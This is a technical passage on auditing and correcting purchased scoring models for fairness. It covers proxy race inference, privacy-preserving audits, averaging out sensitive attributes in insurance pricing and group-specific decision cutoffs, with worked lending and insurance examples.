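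The standard substitute in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates race from a person's surname and address:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

Suppose half the people with a certain surname are black and half are white, and a district is home to 4 in every 10,000 of the country's black residents and 1 in every 10,000 of its white residents. Someone with that surname who lives there then has an 80% chance of being black. The method assumes that, among people of the same race, surname and address are unrelated, which is not quite true because relatives often live near each other.

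BISG also depends on census tables that few other countries have. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) replaces the name tables with lists of typical names for each group, which a language model can write. The paper reports accurate results on American voter files and on Lebanon's voter registry, where the groups were religious sects.

The errors are large enough to change the result of an audit. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) compared predictions from a version of BISG that also uses first names with the races that 1.85 million North Carolina voters had reported. The method labelled nearly a third of black voters as white when it assigned each person their most probable race. Among black and white voters only, 77% of those it labelled black and 89% of those it labelled white had reported that race.

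Suppose that a lender accepts 40% of white applicants and 30% of black applicants, and infers their race with the same accuracy. The group labelled white has a selection rate of 0.89 × 40% + 0.11 × 30%, or 38.9%. The group labelled black has a selection rate of 0.77 × 30% + 0.23 × 40%, or 32.3%.

| | White | Black | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True groups | 40% | 30% | 10 points | 0.75 |
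| Inferred groups | 38.9% | 32.3% | 6.6 points | 0.83 |

The inferred labels make the measured gap a third smaller than the true gap. They also raise the ratio above 0.8, so a process that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass it. In general, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (a + b − 1), where a and b are the shares of correct labels in the two inferred groups. Chasalow and colleagues prove an equivalent result for people who live in the same area. A buyer that has self-reported labels for some of its applicants can use them to estimate a and b, then divide the measured gap by (a + b − 1).

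That correction works only if the labelling errors are unrelated to the decision, which they often aren't. When Xin and colleagues compared car insurance premiums, black voters paid $2.66 a month more than white voters using self-reported race, but $3.42 more using inferred race. One likely reason is that the inference method tends to assign people to the majority group in their area. Black people in mostly white areas are often labelled white, so the group labelled black over-represents people in mostly black areas, and premiums in this dataset depend on the postcode.

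Weighting people by their group probabilities loses less information than assigning each person to one group. Someone who is black with probability 0.8 gets a weight of 0.8 in the black average and 0.2 in the white one. In Florida's voter file, Chasalow and colleagues found that assigning each voter to one group overstated the white share of voters by 5.8 percentage points, while averaging the probabilities understated it by 1.4. Osoba and colleagues note that measured gaps can still be too small, because people with uninformative names and addresses count almost equally towards every group.

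Some methods need no demographic labels. Most of those in Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji's *A Survey on Fairness Without Demographics* (2024) look for the people a model serves worst, whoever they are, and try to improve its accuracy for them. Most are ways of training a model, so the buyer of a black-box model can use only the search step, by looking for clusters of cases with unusually many errors. This may uncover a problem nobody suspected, but it can't show whether women are accepted less often than men.

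### Audits in which neither side shows its data

Cryptography lets a vendor and a buyer compute a fairness measure together even if the vendor will not release the model for testing and the buyer will not hand over its applicants' data. In *Blind Justice* by Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues (2018), each person splits their group label into two numbers that add up to it. Someone whose label is 1 might pick 7,302 at random, send that to the regulator and send −7,301 to the company that built the model. Neither number reveals the label by itself, and the parties can compute selection rates from these numbers without reassembling any label. The scheme fails if the regulator and the company pool their numbers. The regulator also keeps a digital fingerprint of the model it has approved, so anyone who later doubts a decision can ask the regulator to check that the approved model would have decided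 the same way.

*Fairness Audit of Machine Learning Models with Confidential Computing* (Park, Kim and Lim, 2022) uses secure hardware instead. The model and the test data go into an enclave, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's operator can't read, and only the results come out. This is faster than computing on encrypted data and protects all the test data, including the inputs. However, the design runs only on ordinary processors, not on the graphics chips that large models need, and it is secure only if nobody can break into the enclave.

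LinkedIn uses an encrypted audit in production. One team holds the estimated race probabilities, another holds the scores and outcomes, and only group totals are decrypted. Osoba and colleagues report low bias in the two ranking systems they tested this way. They say testing the software cost at least ten times as much as testing a comparable single-party system. Both teams work for the same company, so the project does not show that a vendor and a buyer who distrust each other could run such an audit.

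Encryption protects the data that go into an audit, but the audit's answers can still reveal which group a person belongs to. *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?*, by Hamman, Chen and Dutta, considers developers who cannot see group labels but may ask a compliance team for the gap in selection rates. The developers submit two models that differ only in their decision on one person. In the lending example, with 1,000 people in group A and 500 in group B, accepting one more person from A raises A's selection rate by 0.1 percentage points, while accepting one more from B raises B's by 0.2. The change in the gap therefore reveals that person's group. Repeating this for everyone takes about one query per person, and far fewer if one group is small.

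Hamman and colleagues propose adding enough random noise to each answer to hide the effect of any one person. LinkedIn instead randomises some of the self-reported labels before the computation starts, and does not measure groups below a minimum size. Either kind of noise makes the measured gap less precise, so a buyer that uses it to protect applicants will need a larger reference set.

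## Averaging the sensitive attribute out of the scores

If a purchased model takes sex or race as an input, the buyer can average the model's scores over the possible values of that attribute, S. Two people with the same other inputs, X, then get the same score regardless of group. The method's other effects depend on how much weight each group gets in the average. Statisticians and actuaries have used the same equation with different weights.

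### How towerDebias works

A good scoring model that uses S estimates E(Y|X,S), the average outcome among people who share the same X and the same S. The buyer would rather have E(Y|X), the average outcome among everyone with the same X. A standard result in probability, the tower property, connects the two:

E(Y|X) = E[ E(Y|X,S) | X ]

In the earlier example, the full model gave men 0.6 and women 0.4, and this is how everyone in a 90% male occupation got 0.58. To calculate the average, the buyer needs the model's scores but not its formula.

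Hardly any two applicants have exactly the same X, so Matloff and Mittal's towerDebias averages over similar people in the buyer's reference set instead. (The vendor's training data also works.) For each new applicant, the buyer finds the k people in the set whose X is closest to the applicant's, ignoring S, and uses the average of their scores. The buyer doesn't need to know anyone's outcome.

If k is too small, the mix of groups among the neighbours depends on chance. When 20% of similar people belong to group b, for example, about a third of sets of five neighbours contain nobody from b, and the average is just group a's score. If k is too large, the neighbours include people who are not much like the applicant. Matloff and Mittal suggest a low to moderate k, around the point where the correlation between predictions and S stops falling. On their income data, that point was a k of 7 or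 8, while the prediction error kept rising as k grew.

They tested the method on five public datasets, using models they had trained themselves. Even on the COMPAS dataset, they did not correct Northpointe's own score, which was one of the features.

| Data and prediction | S | Correlation of predictions with S | Cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley census, wages | Gender | From about 0.25 to about 0.1 | Under 5% more error |
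| Law students, admission test scores | Race | Fell by more than half; up to about 0.3 at first | About 5% more error |
| COMPAS, reoffending | Race | Fell by 25–50%; up to 0.24 at first | Larger than for wages or test scores |
| Iranian churn, customers leaving | Gender and age | For age, from 0.35–0.7 to below 0.1 | Small |
| Dutch census, prestigious occupation | Gender | Fell by up to 50% | Much larger than on the other data |

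The wage result is the most impressive of these. The typical error was about $25,000 before the correction. It rose by less than $1,000 afterward, except with XGBoost, where it fell by $1,000. Matloff and Mittal also tried fair ridge regression, which limits the influence of S during training. At its strictest setting it reduced the correlation to 0.08, but its error on wages was at least $35,000. An ordinary model with towerDebias got about as low a correlation with a much smaller error.

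The poor Dutch result may be related to the shape of the data. Ten categorical inputs became 61 yes-or-no columns, and in a table like that a record's nearest neighbours are often not very similar to it.

### What the actuaries object to

The tower property can also be written as a sum over groups:

E(Y|X=x) = Σ_s E(Y|X=x, S=s) × P(S=s|X=x)

The last factor, the probability that someone with these inputs belongs to group s, is the source of what the actuaries call proxy discrimination.

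*Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) shows the effect with an invented health insurance portfolio. Women make up 85% of the smokers but only 30% of the non-smokers, and they claim more often than men whether or not they smoke. Smoking itself raises the claim frequency only slightly, from 0.214 to 0.241 among women and from 0.159 to 0.167 among men. But an insurer that ignores sex sees frequencies of 0.229 for smokers and 0.176 for non-smokers. Most of that 0.053 gap exists because smokers are more likely to be women, so the extra amount the insurer charges smokers is mostly for their probable sex.

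Their remedy is to replace P(S=s|X=x) with P(S=s), the share of each group in the whole portfolio:

marginal average = Σ_s E(Y|X=x, S=s) × P(S=s)

The weights are now the same for everybody, so X has no effect on how much each group's score counts. Smokers pay for a frequency of 0.200 and non-smokers for 0.184. Lindholm and colleagues call this the discrimination-free price, and they credit the economists Pope and Sydnor with essentially the same procedure in 2011. towerDebias instead estimates the conditional average, whose weights depend on X.

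The two are easier to compare in a simpler case. A car insurer has bought a model that predicts the chance of a claim. Its customers are split evenly between groups a and b, and evenly between low and high mileage. Group b makes up 20% of the low-mileage drivers and 80% of the high-mileage drivers. At either mileage, the model scores members of b 0.10 higher than members of a.

| | Low mileage | High mileage | Mean, group a | Mean, group b | Gap | Correlation with S |
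|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's score | a: 0.10, b: 0.20 | a: 0.20, b: 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| Conditional average | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.152 | 0.248 | 0.096 | 0.60 |
| Marginal average | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.60 |

In the vendor's model, high mileage adds 0.10 to anyone's score. It still adds 0.10 in the marginal average, but it adds 0.16 in the conditional average. The extra 0.06 is the proxy effect, which arises because a high-mileage driver probably belongs to group b.

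Matloff and Mittal report correlation, which is the same for both corrections here. Both averages are X scaled by different amounts, and scaling doesn't change correlation, so each has a correlation of 0.6 with S. But the gap between group means is 60% larger after conditional averaging than after marginal averaging, so a buyer that tests either method should report the gap as well.

*What is fair?* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2024) turns the objection into a definition by comparing the insurer with a hypothetical rival. The rival's customers carry the same risks, with the same share in each group and at each mileage, but its group b drives no more than group a. A price avoids proxy discrimination only if both insurers would charge the same amount to a driver with a given mileage. The marginal average passes, at 0.15 and 0.25 in both portfolios. The conditional average fails because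 it charges the same low-mileage driver 0.12 at the original insurer and 0.15 at the rival.

Some insurance regulators test for the same thing. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes Colorado's approach, which includes regressing the outcome on traditional underwriting factors, newer variables such as credit data, and race. If the coefficients on the newer variables change when race is added, those variables were partly standing in for race. In the car example, the coefficient on mileage would fall from 0.16 to 0.10. The Federal Trade Commission used the same logic in 2007 to study credit-based insurance scores. Another test measures only how well the other variables predict race, which shows that proxy discrimination is possible but not how much a given model contains.

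The conditional average, however, is the most accurate score that anyone can compute from X alone, and it is calibrated for the portfolio as a whole. If the vendor's scores are right, 12% of low-mileage drivers will claim, but under the marginal average they pay for a 15% claim rate. High-mileage drivers pay for 25% and claim at 28%. Low-mileage drivers therefore subsidise the others and could leave for a competitor that prices on mileage alone. Lindholm and colleagues acknowledge this kind of cross-subsidy and add that the adjustment may be legally unnecessary where the proxy effect doesn't also put a protected group at a systematic disadvantage.

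### The claim that correlation always falls

Conditional averaging does not always reduce the correlation between the predictions and S, as a small example shows. Matloff and Mittal state a general theorem that it does in the version of their paper dated 2 April 2025. Mittal's website lists the paper as under review and mentions no later version.

Let S and e be independent standard normal variables (mean 0, variance 1), and let X = S + e and Y = e. S could be a candidate's standardized age, X a test score that rises with age for reasons unrelated to the job, and Y the candidate's later performance. A model given both X and S predicts Y perfectly by subtracting S from X. Its prediction is e, which is uncorrelated with age.

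A model given only X can't separate the effect of age from the rest of a high test score, so its best prediction is X/2. X/2 has a covariance of 0.5 with S and a standard deviation of √0.5, or about 0.71, so its correlation with S is 0.5/0.71, or about 0.71. Averaging out S has turned a prediction unrelated to age into one strongly correlated with it.

The proof goes wrong when it compares the variances of the two predictions. Correlation is covariance divided by both standard deviations, so a larger variance makes for a lower correlation if the covariance stays the same. The proof takes the averaged prediction to have the larger variance. The law of total variance says the opposite:

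Var[E(Y|X,S)] = Var[E(Y|X)] + E[ Var( E(Y|X,S) | X ) ]

The last term cannot be negative, so averaging cannot increase the variance. In the example, the variance falls from 1 to 0.5. Correcting this step alone would not make the theorem true, because the covariance also changes, rising from 0 to 0.5.

In Matloff and Mittal's own experiments, the correlation sometimes rose. On the COMPAS data, this happened when they applied towerDebias to models already trained under the strictest fairness settings. Those models had little correlation left to remove, so the increase may be due to chance.

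The marginal average does no better in the example. The average value of S is 0, so averaging X − S over S leaves X. X also has a correlation of 0.71 with age, and the gap between its predictions for older and younger candidates is twice that of X/2. Lindholm and colleagues make the related point in *What is fair?* that proxy discrimination can mask differences between groups as well as worsen them.

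This example differs from the car insurer's because of the direction in which the model uses S. The insurer's model scores group b higher at the same mileage, and b also drives more, so both effects widen the gap and removing one narrows it. In the test example, the model marks older candidates down at a given X, which partly offsets their inflated test scores, and removing S removes that offset. The buyer can use paired queries to find out which way the model uses S. If its use of S favours the group that otherwise scores worse, the buyer should expect either kind of averaging to widen the gap.

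### Computing the marginal average by querying the model

With black-box access, the marginal average is easier to compute than the conditional one. Suppose S is sex and 40% of a lender's applicants are women. The lender runs a paired query on each application. The corrected score is 0.4 times the score as a woman plus 0.6 times the score as a man. If S has five categories, the lender needs five queries per application.

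This method doesn't require finding neighbours or choosing k. The lender doesn't need the applicant's own label either, only the overall share of each group, which it can estimate from a voluntary survey. It must use the same weights for everyone, but they don't have to be the population shares. *A Multi-Task Network Approach for Calculating Discrimination-Free Insurance Prices* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) calls these shares the most natural choice and allows others where there is a reason for them.

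Marginal averaging can change the total. In the smoker example, the actual number of claims is 112, but the marginal prices add up to 110.8. The insurer could bring the total back to 112 by raising every price by 1.1%, or by giving women a weight of 48.3% instead of their actual share of 44.8%. The total doesn't change in the car example, because S adds the same amount at both mileages. A lender with a fixed cutoff has a similar problem, since a shift in the average score changes how many people it accepts.

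The marginal average also relies heavily on combinations of X and S that the vendor may have rarely seen. In the smoker portfolio, male smokers account for only 4 claims on 24 units of exposure. Men get 15% of the weight in the conditional average for smokers, but 55% in the marginal average. One more claim by a male smoker would raise the marginal price for all smokers from 0.200 to 0.223. A buyer can't see how often each combination appeared in the vendor's data, but it can count them in its own reference set and treat the corrected scores with caution where a combination is rare.

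Miao and Pesenti (2026), in *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing*, look for a price that avoids the cross-subsidies. They search for the probabilities closest to the real ones that meet two conditions: small changes in S don't affect the price, and the expected loss for each X stays the same. The second condition limits the method's use here, because if a score is just an expected value, keeping that value unchanged for each X gives back the conditional average. The method is more relevant to insurance prices that include a margin for risk.

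### Counterfactual averaging

Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, propose the two-query procedure for classifiers in general and call it counterfactual averaging. They give both values of S a weight of one half, so their score equals the marginal average when the groups are the same size. They tested it on three datasets, each with logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost. The last two methods combine many decision trees.

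The gap in positive predictions narrowed in all nine tests, by between 5% and 53%. For logistic regression on the Adult census data, where S is sex, it fell from 18.7 to 11.6 percentage points. For a random forest on the same data, it fell only from 19.3 to 18.4. Presumably the forest made little direct use of sex, and most of its gap came from other inputs, which averaging does not change. Accuracy never fell by more than 0.7 percentage points. A standard correction that sets group-specific cutoffs to equalise error rates lowered accuracy by about 2.5 to 2.8 points on the Adult data, though it came much closer to its goal.

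As a check on the Adult data, Arévalo and Oliva switched everyone's recorded sex and found a gap of 17.8 points with logistic regression. That gap should have been smaller than the 11.6 points left after averaging. In an ordinary logistic regression, being male moves every score in the same direction, so averaging removes men's advantage and switching the sexes gives it to women. Either the 17.8 figure is wrong or the check used a different model, and the logistic regression result needs repeating before a buyer relies on it.

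Arévalo and Oliva also suggest that buyers use a bound as a fairness certificate, but the bound can't be right. It is meant to limit the gap in average scores between groups among people with the same outcome. It puts this gap, after averaging, at no more than half the average change in score when S is flipped. If a model ignores S, flipping S doesn't change its scores, so the bound would be zero however much the model relied on proxies. The bound also fails in the car example. Flipping S changes every score by 0.10, which makes the bound 0.05, but the gap among drivers who make no claim is 0.060. A buyer should measure the gap directly.

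### When the model never took S as an input

Averaging removes nothing from a model that doesn't use S, because everyone with the same X already has the same score, and the conditional average is that score. The buyer can't compute a marginal average by querying the model either, because it has no input field for S. COMPAS, for example, doesn't use race as an input.

If the car insurer's vendor had trained its model without S, the scores would already be 0.12 and 0.28, the same as the conditional average, and would include the proxy effect. To get 0.15 and 0.25, the insurer would have to know how risk differs between groups at each mileage, and the vendor's scores would not contain that information.

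Running towerDebias on such a model can still seem to work, because a large k smooths the scores. Suppose the insurer chooses a k large enough that a quarter of each driver's neighbours come from the other mileage band. The scores become 0.16 and 0.24, and the gap between the groups falls from 0.096 to 0.048. That is smaller than the gap after marginal averaging, but the insurer has achieved it by giving mileage less weight. If k covered the whole reference set, everyone would get the same score and the gap would disappear. Matloff and Mittal recognise part of this problem when they write that the apparent trade-off between fairness and accuracy as k grows is really the usual trade-off between bias and variance in nearest-neighbour methods. A buyer can check for this smoothing by comparing how strongly the permitted inputs affect the scores before and after the correction.

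Alternatively, the buyer can fit its own model of the outcome on X and S and average that model's predictions over S, which amounts to replacing the purchased model. This requires outcomes and group labels, though not necessarily a label for everyone. Lindholm and colleagues designed a multi-task network that takes only X as input, produces a separate price for each group, and learns to predict the missing labels. On synthetic data with all labels present, it was about as accurate as an ordinary network. When many labels were missing, it did much better than an ordinary network trained only on the complete records.

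Zhang, Liu and Shi (2026), in *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes*, deal with labels that are present but deliberately scrambled. A trusted third party holds the scrambled labels and fits the model, and the insurer never sees anyone's true group. Their estimators correct for the scrambling whether or not the third party knows how often the scrambling changed a label. They also note that none of this is necessary if S adds no information about the outcome once X is known, because the marginal average then equals the prediction from X alone.

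### Why averaging doesn't produce parity

A score that depends only on X will still differ between groups on average if X does. In the car example, a gap of 0.06 remains after marginal averaging because group b drives more. Arévalo and Oliva prove that their method achieves demographic parity when X is unrelated to S, but they acknowledge that the two are related in many real datasets.

Lindholm and colleagues argue that an insurer may be right not to want parity. In their artificial portfolio, expected claims depend on only one permitted input, which has a correlation of 0.1 with the protected trait. Demographic parity would prevent the insurer from using that input, so it would have to charge everyone the same price. A competitor whose customers showed no such correlation could still use it. The fair price for the same person would then depend on who else had bought from that company. Lindholm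 and colleagues add that European Commission guidelines explicitly allow insurers to use an input of this kind.

Forcing parity also brings S back into the calculation. *What is fair?* examines methods that shift inputs or prices by a different amount for each group until the groups' distributions match. Two people with the same X can then pay different prices because they belong to different groups, which is direct discrimination. The shifts would also differ between insurers, and customers might find them hard to understand. Lindholm and colleagues still think such methods may be useful to an insurer that has decided to pursue parity.

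The argument is strongest when the input X measures risk and is linked to the sensitive attribute S only because of who happened to buy the policy. It is weaker in hiring, where inputs such as previous salary or job title may reflect past discrimination.

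## Setting different cutoffs for different groups

Averaging leaves a gap between groups' results wherever their permitted inputs differ. A buyer that wants equal results can keep the model's scores and set a different cutoff for each group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) shows how to choose cutoffs that equalize error rates while keeping the expected loss from errors as low as possible. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes this kind of post-processing as a standard tool.

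To fit the cutoffs, the buyer needs only totals by score, outcome and group, so the lender's table of 1,500 applicants is enough. To apply them, the buyer needs every new applicant's group label, and US law forbids using different cutoffs by race or sex in employment tests.

### The curve of achievable rates

Each cutoff gives a group one true positive rate (TPR) and one false positive rate (FPR). Lowering the cutoff raises both. A plot of these pairs, with the FPR on the horizontal axis, is the group's ROC curve (short for receiver operating characteristic). The lender's score has only three values, so each curve has few points:

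| Lender accepts | A: FPR | A: TPR | B: FPR | B: TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High scores | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| High and middle scores | 0.46 | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| Everybody | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The lender can reach rates between those in the table by accepting some applicants at random. If it accepts all of A's high scorers and a random half of the middle band, A's FPR is 0.31 and its TPR is 0.79, halfway between the second and third rows.

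Hardt and colleagues distinguish two goals. Equal opportunity requires only that the true positive rate match, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group. When scores are finely graded, a fixed cutoff for each group achieves this without a lottery. Equalized odds requires the false positive rate to match as well, so both groups must be at the same point on the plot. Fixed cutoffs achieve this only where the two curves cross, and they may cross only at the useless ends, where the lender accepts nobody or everybody.

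If one group's curve is higher, the model predicts that group better. The buyer can move that group to a point below its curve by using two cutoffs, accepting everyone above the stricter one, refusing everyone below the more lenient one, and deciding at random in between. At any given false positive rate, the highest true positive rate both groups can share is the lower of the two curves, so neither group gets better error rates than the model can achieve for the group it predicts worse.

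### Solving it for the lender

With only three score values, even equal opportunity requires a lottery. The lender now accepts 80 of the 180 qualified people in B. Matching A's rate of 0.64 would mean accepting 115.2 on average, which is 35.2 more. B's middle band contains 75 qualified people, so the lender would need to accept about 47% of that band (35.2/75) at random.

For equalized odds, let a and b be the shares of the two middle bands that the lender accepts. Both rates have to match:

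TPR: 0.64 + 0.30a = 0.444 + 0.417b

FPR: 0.16 + 0.30a = 0.0625 + 0.234b

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.48 = 0.382 + 0.182b. So b is about 0.54, and a is then about 0.10.

| Goal | A's middle band accepted | B's middle band accepted | TPR, A and B | FPR, A and B | B's borrowers who repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (high scores only) | 0% | 0% | 0.64, 0.44 | 0.16, 0.06 | 80% |
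| Equal opportunity | 0% | 47% | 0.64, 0.64 | 0.16, 0.17 | 68% |
| Equalized odds | 10% | 54% | 0.67, 0.67 | 0.19, 0.19 | 67% |
| Equal selection rates | 0% | 67% | 0.64, 0.72 | 0.16, 0.22 | 65% |

The last row is the lottery for demographic parity described earlier, and it overshoots the other two goals. Every correction also makes a loan to someone in B less likely to be repaid than a loan to someone in A, so predictive parity no longer holds.

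The lender is right about 1,120 of the 1,500 applicants in all four rows. Accuracy doesn't change because half the middle band is qualified, so each extra acceptance is as likely to be right as wrong. This result is specific to this table. If the lender had to accept people from the low band, nine in ten of those extra acceptances would be mistakes. With a finer score, the first people the lender added would have repayment probabilities just under 0.5, and each person added further down would reduce expected accuracy by more.

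The results are different for profit, because a default usually costs more than a repaid loan earns. Suppose it costs twice as much. Lending only to high scorers then earns 400 − 2 × 100 = 200 units. Equal opportunity reduces this to 165, and equal selection rates reduce it to 150. The most profitable way to reach exact equalized odds also changes. The lender would now refuse one in 16 of A's high scorers at random and accept 37% of B's middle band, which gives both groups a TPR of 0.60 and an FPR of 0.15 and earns 162 units.

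Hardt and colleagues did this calculation for real scores, using 301,536 American credit records from 2003 and four racial groups. Their hypothetical lender breaks even when 82% of borrowers avoid default. The lender kept 99.3% of the maximum profit with a single cutoff for everyone, 92.8% with equal opportunity, 80.2% with equalized odds and 69.8% with equal selection rates. Equalized odds reduced profit much more than equal opportunity because the lender could no longer benefit from the score's better accuracy for white borrowers.

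### When the buyer sees only decisions

A buyer that receives only "accept" or "refuse" can still flip some decisions at random, by group. For each group it chooses two probabilities: p₁, the chance of accepting someone the model accepted, and p₀, the chance of accepting someone the model refused. The new rates are

new TPR = p₁ × TPR + p₀ × (1 − TPR)

new FPR = p₁ × FPR + p₀ × (1 − FPR)

Both are linear in the unknowns, so with two groups this is a linear programme in four variables, which standard software can solve quickly.

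Without scores, the lender can't direct its extra acceptances to the middle band. It has to choose from all 400 people in B whom the model refused, and only a quarter of them would repay. To meet equal opportunity, it has to accept 35% of them, or 141 people, of whom 106 would default. With scores, it had to accept only 70 people, of whom 35 would default. Accuracy falls from 75% to 70%.

Exact equalized odds gives worse results without scores. In the most accurate solution, the lender refuses 25% of the people the model accepted in A and accepts 6% of those the model refused in B. Both groups end up with a TPR of 0.48, compared with 0.67 when the lender has scores. About 81 qualified people in A lose loans, while about six in B gain one. A buyer negotiating with a vendor should therefore insist on scores, preferably finely graded ones.

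*Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) combines the two approaches. It starts with a cutoff for each group, then flips some decisions at random until the group reaches its target error rates.

### Accepting some slack

Most buyers don't need the rates to match exactly. Cruz and Hardt give a linear programme for approximate parity, with the largest permitted gap, r, as an input. Write N₁ and N₀ for the numbers of qualified and unqualified people in a group, c₁ for the cost of refusing a qualified person, and c₀ for the cost of accepting an unqualified one. The buyer chooses a point (FPR, TPR) for each group so as to

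minimise the sum over groups of c₀ × N₀ × FPR + c₁ × N₁ × (1 − TPR)

subject to |TPR_A − TPR_B| ≤ r and |FPR_A − FPR_B| ≤ r

with each point on or below that group's own curve. Cruz and Hardt have released software that solves this.

With r = 0.05, the lender that loses twice as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan no longer has to refuse any of A's high scorers. It accepts 35% of B's middle band, which gives B a TPR of 0.59, and earns 174 instead of 162. In an example from Cruz and Hardt with finer scores, the same slack removes the lottery altogether.

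Slack doesn't always remove the need for a lottery. In *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Debiasing Trained Machine Learning Models*, Alabdulmohsin and Lucic (2021) construct a case where the most accurate rule with equal selection rates must accept 70% of one group's uncertain cases at random. In that case, the lottery remains necessary at any slack below about 17 points.

The buyer also needs slack because it knows the true rates only approximately. Morgan and Pass, in *Achieving Fair Treatment in Algorithmic Classification*, conclude that a buyer with only a sample of past cases can promise at most approximate parity. They also warn against measuring slack as the difference between the rates when the decision is rare. If a system searches 1% of a minority for weapons and nobody else, the difference is only one percentage point, yet the whole burden falls on one group. They instead use the ratio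 between the rates, which is infinite here.

### Equal scores, different decisions

Under equal opportunity, the lender refuses everyone in A with a middle score, while someone in B with the same score has a 47% chance of a loan. The lender's score is calibrated, so applicants with that score are equally likely to repay in either group. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) classes group cutoffs as a method that mainly serves fairness between groups rather than consistent treatment of similar individuals.

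Hardt and colleagues reply that somebody has to bear the burden of the model's uncertainty. A single cutoff puts it on qualified people in groups that the model predicts badly or scores low. Group cutoffs shift more of it to the lender, which can pay for better data. They also acknowledge that the correction sometimes amounts to affirmative action, and they show that a buyer can't always tell when it does.

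Their demonstration uses two imaginary worlds. In one, the score adds points for a trait such as the language spoken at home, which only reveals a person's group, and the correction removes this profiling by taking those points away. In the other, the score is wealth, and repayment depends on nothing else, so the correction introduces a preference by marking people up or down for their group. The scores, outcomes and group labels have exactly the same statistics in both worlds, so a reference set containing only these can't show which world the buyer is in. To tell, the buyer would need to know what the model's inputs mean.

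One objection to the lottery is that chance should not decide who gets a loan. This objection is weak for the lender's middle band, since half of these people would repay and the score can't show which half. It is stronger when the lottery turns down high scorers in group A. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic make the lottery less abrupt by letting the chance of acceptance rise steadily over a range of scores, so that two people in the same group with nearly equal scores have nearly equal chances. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) also examines randomly drawn cutoffs, with a separate distribution for each group when the aim is equal selection rates.

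A buyer that dislikes lotteries can't avoid them by rounding the probabilities. Rounding 47% down to zero restores the original decisions, and Putzel and Lee (2022) warn in *Blackbox Post-Processing for Multiclass Fairness* that the same can happen whenever a buyer picks each person's most likely outcome instead of drawing one at random. Each applicant should also get only one draw, or people could reapply until they got the outcome they wanted.

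### Levelling down

A parity rule limits the gap between two groups' rates but not their level, so refusing everybody satisfies it perfectly. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) use the term "levelling down" for a correction that makes the better-off group worse off without helping anyone else.

One example is a system that screens for future lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. Relabelling Black patients whose risk is uncertain as high risk catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. If a gap remains, the hospital could close it by relabelling some white patients as low risk, but more of their cancers would then go undetected and no Black patient would benefit.

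Software that maximises accuracy subject to parity tends to close part of the gap by lowering the better-off group's rate, because both groups include uncertain decisions, and changing those loses the least accuracy. Mittelstadt and colleagues found this when they ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits. The standard reports showed only the gap, so they hid the better-off group's loss. In the lender's figures, refusing one in 16 of A's high scorers turns away 25 people, 20 of whom would have repaid, and none of those loans goes to B.

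*Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case of this effect at an Ontario college. The researchers built a model like the one the college buys to predict which students will complete their programmes, then corrected its outputs without changing the model itself. One method set each group's cutoff so that about half its students were predicted to succeed. Among international students who did succeed, the share correctly predicted to do so fell from 98% to 50%. The college would have had to offer support to about half of all students, far more than its advisers could see. Much of this damage came from the 50% target. The uncorrected model predicted success for 76% of domestic and 92% of international students, and a target in that range would have done less harm.

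Lowering one group's rate is easier to defend when the groups compete for something scarce. If the lender had money for only 500 loans, equal opportunity would require a TPR of 0.57 for both groups, and about 45 loans would go to B instead of A. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down can be justified where it removes an entrenched advantage in access to a limited good, or as a temporary protest that forces an institution to act. They doubt that developers often have such reasons in mind.

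Their alternative sets a minimum rate for every group instead of a maximum gap. If the lender requires a TPR of at least 0.64 in both groups, it gets the equal opportunity row of the table, with A unchanged. It would gain nothing by lowering A's rate. However, raising a group all the way to the minimum may mean overturning decisions the model made with fairly high confidence, which reduces accuracy more than moving both groups' rates toward each other.

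### Small reference sets and small groups

Putzel and Lee measured how well a correction holds up on new cases, after extending the decision-only method to predictions with three or five possible outcomes. On the cases used for fitting, the gap between groups disappeared in all four of their datasets. They then fitted the correction on 80% of each dataset and tested it on the rest, rotating until every case had served as a test:

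| Dataset | Cases | Gap before | Gap on new cases | Accuracy before | Accuracy on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam | 22,406 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 88% | 83% |
| Parkinson's disease | 5,875 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 93% | 82% |
| Cannabis use | 1,885 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 74% | 61% |
| Obesity | 1,490 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 78% | 41% |

The gap shrank only in the largest dataset. These problems are harder than a loan decision because the correction had to estimate 18 probabilities for three outcomes and 50 for five, compared with only four for an accept-or-refuse decision with two groups.

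The lender still has reason for caution. If it fits the equal opportunity correction on all 1,500 applicants, the usual 95% margin on the remaining TPR gap is about 7 percentage points either way. That is much smaller than the original 20-point gap, but either group could still have the lower TPR. Theoretical guarantees don't help with a sample this small. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic prove a limit on how large a gap in selection rates can remain after their correction, but for 1,500 people in two groups that limit is about 91 points. It covers the worst case, and real gaps will usually be far smaller, so the buyer has to measure them on held-out cases.

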